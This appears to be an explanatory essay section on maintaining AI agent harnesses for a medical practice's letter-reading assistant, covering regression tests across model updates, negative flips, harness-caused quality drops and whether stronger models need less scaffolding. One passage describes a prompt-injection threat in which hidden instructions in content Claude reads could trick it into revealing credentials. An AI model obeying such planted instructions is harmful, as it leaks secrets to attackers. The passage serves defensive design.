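Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84% with the same compaction setup. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a larger compaction budget didn't help. Anthropic credits the newer models with choosing better what to remember. But they may also be better at searching, and Opus is a more expensive line than Sonnet, so the figures don't isolate the effect of memory.

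Harnesses often put every tool result into the context or filter the results by fixed rules. In a second comparison, Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results itself. This is better evidence that a harness can limit a strong model, because the model was the same both times. The practice's trimmer also decides what the assistant sees, so a new model might do better if it chose the relevant paragraphs itself.

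### Keeping a register and rerunning the tests

The practice can't retest an accommodation if nobody remembers why it exists. It needs a register like this one, which links each part of the harness to a failure and a test.

| Part | Reason for it | Test to rerun | When to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split long letters in two | Omitted doses above three pages | Long letters, whole and split | Whole letters do at least as well |
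| Trim letters to the medicine paragraphs | Omitted doses above three pages | Long letters, full and trimmed | Full letters do at least as well |
| Block saving when dose counts differ | Omissions that nobody can see | Letters with planted omissions | Errors without it stay within the limit |
| Require a doctor to send prescriptions | Mistakes that could reach a patient | Attempts to send without approval | Never on the strength of better accuracy alone |

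*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of test cases, including past failures, whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or main documents change. The practice should also run the set whenever the harness changes. It should add recent letters to the set, because people gradually tune a system to any test set they use repeatedly.

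Providers often decide when the model changes. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the model down. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, though some developers may have tested without saying so. After its model was shut down, one application identified every dog as a golden retriever, which hid the failure. Several of Anthropic's notices gave only about 60 days, so the test set has to exist before the notice arrives.

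The retest starts with the old model and the full harness as the baseline. Testers then run the new model with the full harness, and again with one part missing each time. If they accept a removal, they repeat the process from the smaller harness.

The practice has to repeat the test because parts can overlap. Trimming and splitting both protect against omissions in long letters, so removing one might make no difference, while removing both brings the omissions back. Parts can also work only in combination. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a small model did no better with a "ledger" alone than with no harness. With both the ledger and a file of lessons, it scored 0.076 higher than with no harness on the development tasks and 0.092 higher on new ones. For an even smaller model, removing an "exit gate" did not lower its score on the development tasks but lowered it by 0.077 on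 new ones. If two parts address the same failure, the practice should test them separately and together, and confirm any removal on new letters.

Finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify a removal. If the new model handles 100 whole long letters without an error, its true error rate could still be about 3%. As in the breast-screening trial, the practice should decide in advance how much worse the simpler version may be, then test enough letters to rule out a larger drop in performance.

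### Looking for new failures

A new model can do better on average and still fail at work the old one handled. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test. When they shuffled the model labels to see what chance would produce, they found almost no changes with the same procedure.

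| Change of model | Questions | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
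| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu deliberately chose question sets on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so an easier task would probably show fewer changes in both directions. They cite an earlier study of small models in which a single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes. The practice can't run every letter 50 times, but it can run each one a few times and then rerun those whose results seem to have changed.

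*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term *negative flip* for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The rate is

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

If the old model got 160 letters right and the new one gets 8 of those wrong, the negative flip rate is 5%. Somebody should read the new failures, because they may need an accommodation the harness doesn't have. As the paper's title indicates, no signal predicts negative flips in every setting, so the practice has to look for them by rerunning the letters.

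Some new failures involve format. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions dropped by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. An extra heading above the list wouldn't bother a pharmacist, but it might break the code that counts doses. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the request called for Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested metadata.

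The instruction also affects how many cases break. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models as judges of search results. With one prompt, 2.3% of judgements got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Another prompt produced much higher rates in nearly every model family. If many letters break at once, rewording the instruction is worth trying before adding new structure.

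### When the harness is at fault

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes the decline to three changes to its products, mainly to the Claude Code harness.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the answers less intelligent |
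| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, then at every turn because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says that its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, was unaffected. Anthropic is reporting on its own product here, but a customer with a fixed test set could have checked the claim by sending the same tasks through the API.

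The instruction to keep text short was an accommodation for Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to test every change to this prompt on each model separately, and to limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for.

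Harnesses change so often that such faults are easy to miss. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model on 50 programming tasks, twice each. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Much of that range could be chance, because two runs of the same release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks, which by itself would spread 35 scores over about 10 points. The rise in token use is clearer, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The project's automated checks tested whether the code ran, not how well the agent worked, so they caught none of the declines in quality that the team examined.

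If the practice changes both the model and the harness, it should test all four combinations. Suppose the old model gets 180 of 200 letters right in the old harness and 166 in the new one, while the new model gets 188 and 171. The new model does better in both harnesses, but switching to the new harness lowers both models' scores. Somebody who tested only the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new harness would see a fall from 180 to 171 and probably blame the new model.

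### Parts that restrict what the system may do

Splitting a letter compensates for a weak ability, so it is no longer needed once that ability improves. Requiring a doctor to send each prescription restricts what the assistant may do, which limits the harm from any mistake, including one caused by malicious text in a letter. A more accurate assistant can still make such mistakes.

A restriction can become more necessary as a model becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by Claude ran in the same place as the credentials for other services. An attacker could hide an instruction in something Claude read and trick it into revealing those credentials. Giving each credential narrow permissions would reduce the damage, but this assumes Claude can't do much with a limited credential, and that assumption becomes less safe as Claude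 becomes more capable. Anthropic instead moved the credentials out of the generated code's reach.

Restrictions still need reviewing. Anthropic suggests that users confirm actions that are hard to reverse, but it also describes a Claude Code mode in which a second Claude checks whether commands are safe. It advises using this mode only when users trust the general direction of the task. Letting the practice's assistant send prescriptions would change its permitted use, so the safety officer would need evidence about possible harm, attacks and how quickly someone could reverse a mistake, as well as a better accuracy score.

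Some parts are harder to classify. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), parts that compensate for weaknesses will probably become unnecessary, but there is no obvious reason why parts that manage context should depend on the model's strength. Anthropic's resets managed context and still became unnecessary, because they were there to compensate for a habit of Sonnet 4.5. The reason recorded in the register is therefore a better guide than a part's type to whether it is still needed.

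### Will better models make the structure unnecessary?

Some developers expect most of this structure to disappear. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* argues that a single prompt can now do what required a pipeline with complex code in 2024, and advises developers to build harnesses they can easily take apart. It reports that the company Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions.

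The best evidence for this view comes from Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They gave agents 24 hours to build machine-learning programs for 30 past competitions. One agent worked in a single long session with a few simple tools, and the others used four elaborate published harnesses. With GLM 5.2, the simple agent won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best elaborate harness. None of the elaborate harnesses did significantly better than the simple agent with any leading model. Adding structure to the simple agent didn't help, and running three agents that could message each other lowered the medal rate from 55.7% to 33.3% on a smaller set of tasks.

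One elaborate harness did come out ahead with Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, though the intervals overlapped. This fits *HarnessX* (2026), where improving the harness raised the weakest agent's score by 44 percentage points but added only 1.1 on a benchmark where the score was already near its maximum. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) concludes that stronger models leave less to fix, so developers must add structure more selectively to avoid breaking what already works.

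Brilliantov and colleagues built the simple agent themselves and acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported a similar result on other long tasks in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It found no significant advantage for Claude Code over a very simple loop with Opus 4.5, or for OpenAI's Codex over METR's own harness with GPT-5. In one run, Opus 4.5 stuck to a four-step plan in Claude Code and submitted a poor solution when it could have gone back.

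The best evidence on the other side is a preregistered experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models on general research tasks using a plain loop and two harnesses that plan first. Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models, but the results contradicted him. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, more than it did for either of the smaller Claude models.

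That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures makes the gap 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning, so the planning steps may have replaced thinking the models would normally do themselves. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. The experiment shows that structure can still matter a lot for a strong model, but it doesn't show that this happens in an ordinary deployment with reasoning on. Using a public leaderboard of agents, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also find that the harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the model.

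Others want reliability that doesn't depend on the model, and slow progress in model reliability supports their view. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, and more slowly than accuracy. Even current leading models were only modestly consistent when they repeated a task.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Experiments like the one with the competitions measure average performance, and they make a strong case for removing structure that supports a weak ability. In Gowda's scene editor, for example, code added 58 points to the smallest model's score but only one to the strongest's. Average scores are much less useful for judging a check meant to catch rare, serious errors, because such a check barely changes them. MAKER's voting caught only about one wrong move in a thousand, but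 those moves would have ruined the run if left uncorrected.

The practice's dose count is a similar check. If a new model omits a dose in one letter in a thousand, the count may catch only one error a month. Running the count takes almost no effort, so false alarms would be the main reason to remove it. The practice should still plant a few omissions after every update, because a count that flags no errors may have stopped working.
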